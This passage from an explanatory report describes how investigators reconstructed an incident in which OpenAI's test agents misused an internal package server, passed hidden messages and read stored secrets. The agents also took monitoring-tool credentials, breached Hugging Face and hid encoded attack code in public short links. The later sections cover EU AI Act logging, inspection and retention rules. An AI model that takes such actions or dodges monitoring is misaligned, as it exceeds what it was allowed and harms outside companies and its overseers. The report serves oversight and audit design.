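Wijk and colleagues describe in unusual detail the access OpenAI gave them. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted computing credit. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, raised the limits on how fast the researchers could use its model, and let them question nine of its own researchers. After Wijk and colleagues reported gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. They consider the arrangement an excellent precedent.

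The same description gives a sceptic plenty to work with:

- OpenAI set the dates, from 26 June to 13 July, and supplied all the data. The researchers could request more but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the damage and the quality of the company's response.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100.
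- The researchers kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders. They say this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

The completeness test partly addresses the concern about selected data. It showed that the first set contained less than a third of the relevant activity, and OpenAI then supplied a much fuller set. The researchers also state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they mark it.

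The limits on dates and questions are harder to overcome. The researchers couldn't examine why staff let the test continue on 27 June, or what the agents did on 19 July, when, according to OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its monitoring tool. OpenAI's list of events includes no change to the tool's records. An outsider would want to check that none was made, because the tool is one of the main sources for the rest of the account.

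### Public traces found in September

The agents also left evidence on public websites, where anyone could examine it without OpenAI's permission. On 11 September, the team at the startup Parse learned that OpenAI's agents had tried to use its product in June. While looking for more signs of them, the team found a chain of shortened web links. Each link led to a page with a piece of encoded text and the address of the next link. The pieces from one chain, joined and decoded, formed a program for scanning Hugging Face's internal network.

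The team and several other researchers then collected links from the period of the attack and rebuilt more than 80,000 pieces of code and data. They published the results on 25 September as Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own evidence. It had known that the agents used link shorteners but did not know about this list, which had been public for more than two months. The links contained access keys, which Hugging Face had cancelled in July.

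OpenAI's August report had already described several of the details in *Swarm traces*, including the agents' access to Hugging Face's internal messaging service, so the paper's claim that none had been publicly disclosed is too strong. The new material adds detail, such as a search of Hugging Face's Slack messages for information about the test. It is valuable mainly because it comes from a source that neither company selected, although the public version leaves out credentials, personal data and details of Hugging Face's systems.

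The 80,000 items can't be compared directly with Hugging Face's 17,600 actions, because the links contain programs that agents prepared and that may never have run. Hugging Face also considers the items duplicates of ones it already had. To establish that a program ran, an investigator needs a matching entry from the machine it targeted.

### The delay between access and discovery

The dates in these reports show how long each kind of access went unnoticed, and which record finally revealed it.

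| Access | Start | Discovery | Delay | Record that revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents exchange messages through Artifactory | 12 May | 26 May, by an OpenAI team | 2 weeks | An agent's activity, as seen by staff |
| Agents gain administrator control of Artifactory | 26 June | 5 July, by OpenAI's responders | 9 days | Unusual activity found after the server failed |
| Agents obtain internal data from Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July, by Hugging Face | Under 3 days | Several security alerts that fitted together |
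| The same access | 11 July | 20 July, by OpenAI | 9 days | Credentials in the agents' outside storage account |
| Agents leave code and keys in public links | By 13 July | September, by outside researchers | About 2 months | Public scans of web links |

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion about a week before OpenAI did, even though OpenAI had a record of the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face was watching for intruders in its own systems. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of reasoning on staff use of coding agents and covered research tests less well. AISI also found its own agents acting outside a test in July. The discovery took three days, and the first sign was a network alert.

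Once the companies knew, they gave notice fairly quickly. Hugging Face published its disclosure three days after it shut the agents out. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. Smaller services waited much longer for an explanation. Parse learned of the agents' June visits more than ten weeks later.

OpenAI says that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and nobody outside the company has checked it. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. On 27 June, responders had an alert, the name of the test and evidence that the agents were misusing Artifactory, but they let the test continue.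 OpenAI now expects staff who receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

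## What must be logged, how long it is kept, and who may inspect it

OpenAI invited the outside researchers who studied its agents, set the dates and supplied the data. A legal duty to keep logs and show them to an inspector would make outsiders less dependent on a company's goodwill. The EU's AI Act contains such duties, but they cover only some AI systems and haven't taken effect yet.

### The AI Act's logging duties

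The duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which the Act lists in two annexes. Annex III includes systems that screen job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. The refund agent probably belongs to neither group. If the shop also used an agent to rank job applications, that agent would normally be high-risk.

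The Act divides the work between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it.

| Article | Who has the duty | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months |

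These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems under the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Older guides give the start date as August 2026, as does Sharif's proposed log format, which is dated 19 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets six months as the minimum period for keeping logs. The period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, particularly data-protection law, may provide exceptions. Banks and other financial institutions must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. The article doesn't specify when the six months begin, but Sharif counts from the end of the agent's session.

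The words "under its control" limit both retention duties. If the hiring agent runs on its developer's servers, the developer may hold most of the logs, and the shop only has to keep the ones it controls. Flux Point Studios, a software company, warns that an AI system is often used for longer than the contract with the vendor that hosts it lasts. A shop that relies on its vendor's logs could lose them when it changes vendors, so the contract should require the vendor to hand over the logs.

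### What Article 12 leaves open

The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out what the logs are for and mostly leaves their contents to the provider. The system must be able to record events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, help the provider monitor the system once it is on the market, and help the deployer monitor it in use.

The article lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. These logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database that the system searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. No other part of the article requires a record of which database a system used.

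The hiring agent's provider must therefore use the three purposes to decide whether to record each database query. A record of the agent reading a table of staff medical records would plainly help to identify a risk. A routine read of a job application is harder to classify. But nobody can predict which routine reads will matter later, and short records take up little space, so it makes sense to record every query.

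Article 12 also does not require hash chains, signatures or a recorder outside the agent's reach, so a text file that any administrator can edit could satisfy its wording. The system must "technically allow" logging, but the article does not require the deployer to turn it on. A deployer that left it off would have trouble meeting its separate duty to monitor the system.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI share the work, a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls isn't enough to comply with Article 12. Many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation, or oversight that nobody exercised, and such a log may show none of these. This is a good reason to record more, but Article 12 gives only the purposes of logging, not the specific list of events that the paper reads into it.

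### The standards in preparation

The EU leaves much of this detail to *harmonised standards*. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, companies that follow it can presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. Two drafts deal with logging, and *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) describes how they fit together.

| | ISO/IEC 24970 | prEN 18229-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | International | European |
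| Role | Sets technical requirements for AI system logs | Connects those requirements to the AI Act |
| Status in June 2026 | Final draft | Draft open for comment |

The 2025 version of the international draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, groups the events that trigger a log entry into categories that include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and human interventions. Its headings do not list tool calls or database queries, though an entry for a user's request might include them. The draft also has a clause on monitoring the logging component for anomalies, which heartbeats could help with.

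VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, notes that the draft imposes no fixed schema. Two companies could both comply and still produce logs that an auditor can't easily join. On storage, the summary covers secure backups and rules about who may read, write or delete entries, but doesn't mention hash chains or signatures.

According to the draft's introduction, developers can't fully know what is important to log until the system is running. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log and another on protecting logs. Operators that choose their log fields in advance should therefore expect to add some later.

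A catalogue entry for the international standard gives 14 June 2027 as its European publication date. If that date holds, companies with Annex III systems will have less than six months to apply the standard before their duties begin. The European standard depends on the international one and was at an earlier stage of development.

Until then, companies should be wary of products that claim to match these standards. Sharif's format includes a mapping to them, but it describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard for AI life-cycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one for transparency, when both are about logging. It also attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, which sets no retention period. These errors don't weaken the format's hash chain, but they make the mapping poor evidence of compliance.

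### Singapore's principles for agents

Singapore organised a conference in May 2026 that led to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. In a companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Two of them, traceable identity and auditability, correspond closely to an access trail. A third, least privilege, means giving an agent only the permissions it needs, which also leaves an auditor fewer places to check.

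The principles have no legal force, but they are useful mainly because they concern agents specifically, while Article 12 covers every kind of high-risk AI. Bengio and colleagues also stress that responsibility is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects, none of which can make an agent trustworthy alone. In the shop, for example, the model's provider may hold the only copy of some prompts, while the cloud company holds the network logs.

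### The Commission's powers of inspection

The AI Act gives the European Commission its own powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can first request information from a provider under Article 91. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the provider faces fines if it doesn't respond or if its answer is incomplete or misleading. But the provider still does the searching and sends the Commission what it finds.

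Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model directly when that information is insufficient or when the office is investigating a systemic risk. The office can demand access to the model and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Commission to request a model's weights, the source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and the provider must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation. METR's researchers could not search OpenAI's systems, but an inspector with employee-level access might be able to.

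The regulation doesn't name logs of past agent runs in its list of examples. Some of these logs would be on the hosting infrastructure, but others might not be. The package server that OpenAI's agents misused was part of a research network, and a provider could argue that the server had nothing to do with hosting the model. The Commission might then have to rely on an information request, in which the provider chooses the extracts it supplies.

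Under one provision, the Commission may require a provider to turn off any logging that would record the Commission's own access, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. Otherwise, the provider could read the inspectors' prompts and work out what they suspect or adjust the model to pass. But an intruder who used an inspector's account while logging was off might also leave no record. The provider could limit this risk by turning off logging for named accounts only and recording when logging stops and resumes. The Commission could also keep its own log of the session and give a hash of that log to a third party.

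The regulation also has rules meant to keep the experts independent. Before appointing one, the Commission must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The expert must declare any interests and maintain suitable security. The provider may object with reasons, but the Commission chooses the expert.

### Logs, extracts or a report

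An inspector who can search the raw logs can look for accesses that nobody mentioned. An inspector who receives extracts can test them for gaps, as METR and Redwood's researchers did at OpenAI, but depends on the company to fill them. An inspector who receives only a written report can check little beyond whether it is consistent.

| Arrangement | What the inspector gets | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
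| AI Act, Article 21 | The automatic logs of a high-risk system, after a reasoned request by an authority | Only logs under the provider's control |
| AI Act, Article 91 | Documents and information about a general-purpose model | The provider selects them |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Direct access to a general-purpose model, possibly with its hosting infrastructure | The regulation doesn't name past logs |
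| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Transcripts and a copy of a message board | OpenAI supplied them and set the questions |

Article 21 comes closest to providing an access trail, but a log can comply with Article 12 without recording individual queries. An authority that receives such a log gets a raw file with little information in it.

METR has asked for much more, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers would get complete transcripts or the original environments, run the models themselves and interview staff. They could also search the training data to find out how often a model had behaved similarly during training. METR concedes that a full investigation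 could take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, but their value depends on what the auditor may inspect. California's approach includes a registry of auditors, which can help a company find a qualified auditor, but being listed doesn't give an auditor access to logs. In 2026, AI companies voluntarily pledged to accept embedded evaluators and outside auditors. Embedded evaluators could in principle search a company's records as employees do, but if their access rests on a voluntary pledge, the company may be able to narrow or end it.

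Any auditor should be able to choose the dates and search terms, get records directly from outside parties such as the payment company, and publish a finding that some logs were missing. If the auditor couldn't report missing logs, readers couldn't tell whether an audit found no problems because there were none or because the records were incomplete.

### Personal data and secrets in the trail

Giving many people access to the full audit trail is risky because it can contain customers' addresses, working passwords and the company's source code. An intruder who steals the trail gets all of these at once and can use it as a guide to the company's systems. An operator can reduce this risk and still keep the trail.

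*Minimisation* means recording only what an auditor will need. For an order lookup, the log can store a result fingerprint, which identifies the order without copying the customer's address into the log.

*Encryption by field* gives different parts of a record different keys, so that a developer looking for a fault doesn't see the customer.

| Part of the record | How the shop stores it | Who can read it |
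|---|---|---|
| Time, tool and outcome | Plain text | Developers and auditors |
| Customer and order number | Encrypted, with a key for each customer | Auditors |
| Full query results | Encrypted, in a separate store | Auditors, after a second person approves |
| System prompt | Encrypted, in a separate store | Auditors who have signed a confidentiality agreement |
| Passwords and tokens | Keyed hash only | Nobody |

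Encrypted fields are harder to search. An investigator who wants every record about one customer can't simply search for her number. The shop therefore needs a separate index of which records concern whom, and that index is sensitive too.

*Separated access* means that no single person can read, change and delete the records. Storage administrators don't have the decryption keys, and the auditors who have the keys can't delete anything. An administrator could still destroy the encrypted files, which is one reason to keep a second copy elsewhere.

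The shop should also log what its auditors read. An auditor who can open records to check a suspicious refund could also look up a neighbour's orders. Each time she opens a record, the system can write her name, the record number and the case she is working on to a log she can't edit. Someone outside her team can then look for reads that don't belong to any case. The Commission is an exception because it has the power to turn off logging of its own access, so it needs its own control over what its inspectors read.

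Secrets also need protection from the other parties to a case. Suppose an agent attacks a company, the company gives its server logs to the Commission, and the Commission brings a case against the agent's developer. The developer has a right to answer the evidence, but the logs may describe the company's defences. Under the Commission's regulation, a limited number of named outside lawyers and technical experts may normally read the unredacted file, but they must not pass it to the developer. If one of them takes a job with the developer within three years of the investigation's end, both that person and the developer must inform the Commission. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold a document even from these lawyers and experts.

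### Deleting content without breaking the chain

Under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a customer can ask the shop for a copy of her personal data, including any in the audit trail, and in many cases can ask the shop to erase it. The shop can refuse to erase data that it has a legal duty to keep or needs for a legal claim. Surapani and colleagues argue that people should be able to contest what an agent did on their behalf, and erasing the record early would make that harder for the customer.

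Erasing the customer's data from a record changes the record's hash, which breaks the hash chain. Sharif's answer is a *tombstone*, a replacement record that keeps the old record's number, time and hash and gives the reason for the deletion. The next record in the chain contains the same hash, so a checker can confirm that the hashes match.

However, the hash chain cannot detect changes to a tombstone. The stored hash covers the original record, which no longer exists, so nobody can recompute it. If an employee changes the time on the tombstone from 14:02 to 16:02, the stored hash still matches the next record and the chain passes the check. Sharif also recommends keeping a plain hash of the erased content, where the record had one. Someone could use that hash to confirm a guess about a short entry, so his claim that a tombstone removes all personal data is too strong.

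A better design keeps the content in a separate store from the start, as Agent Flight Recorder does. In its place, the record in the chain contains a hash computed from the content and a long random number:

*c* = *H*(random number, content)

The shop keeps the random number with the content in the separate store. To erase the content, it deletes both, so nobody can test guesses against *c*. The record in the chain doesn't change, so every hash is still valid and the time is still protected.

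Backups make deletion harder, because the content may also exist on a dozen old disks. If the shop encrypts everything about customer 2093 with her own key and then destroys every copy of that key, the encrypted data becomes unreadable everywhere, including on write-once storage. The chain can cover the encrypted text, which doesn't change when the key is destroyed. The shop must also remove the customer from the index.

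After the erasure, an auditor can still see that the refund agent read one order at 14:02, but not whose order it was. A dishonest employee might erase details to hide an access, so each erasure should have its own record with the customer's request number and a second person's approval. If the shop received 40 requests in a year and the log has 43 erasures, the auditor should ask about the extra three.

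### Longer or shorter retention

The main argument for keeping logs longer is that people often discover misuse late. For example, a company that kept logs for six months and learned of the Copilot audit-log gap in August 2025 would have had no logs from before February to investigate.

Annual audits also need more than six months of logs. If an auditor starts on 1 January 2029 to review all of 2028, a six-month log will be missing January to June. If she needs three months for the work, the shop has to keep records for 15 months. Sharif recommends 12 months for high-risk systems to allow for audits and investigations, which would be three months too short in this example.

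The EU AI Act requires providers to keep a high-risk system's technical documentation for ten years, but it may let them delete the system's logs after six months. Five years later, an authority could still read how a hiring agent was supposed to work but might find no record of what it did.

Storage is cheap, so the main reason to keep records for less time is the harm that old ones can do. If the shop handles 3,000 refunds a month, each for a different customer, a thief who copies the audit trail gets data on 18,000 people from six months of records, or 108,000 from three years. Old prompts and commands can also be used to monitor employees, which nobody intended when the shop began collecting them. Data-protection law also requires a reason for keeping personal data, and the possibility that it might be useful one day is a poor basis for a retention period.

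The shop doesn't have to choose one period for everything. For the refund agent, it could use these:

| Material | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full query results | 30 days | They are the most sensitive part |
| Customer, order number and arguments | 15 months | An annual audit needs them |
| Time, tool, outcome and hashes | 3 years | They reveal little about customers and help with late discoveries |
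| Anything connected with an open investigation | Until it ends | Automatic deletion could destroy evidence |

The hiring agent would need a longer first period. If its automatic logs include query results, the shop normally has to keep those for at least six months as well.

The last row of the table works only if someone can quickly stop automatic deletion in every component and at every outside company that holds part of the trail. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but many can't prove that the policies cover their specific AI systems. The shop can test its own coverage by choosing one refund from five months ago and asking staff to produce every record of it.
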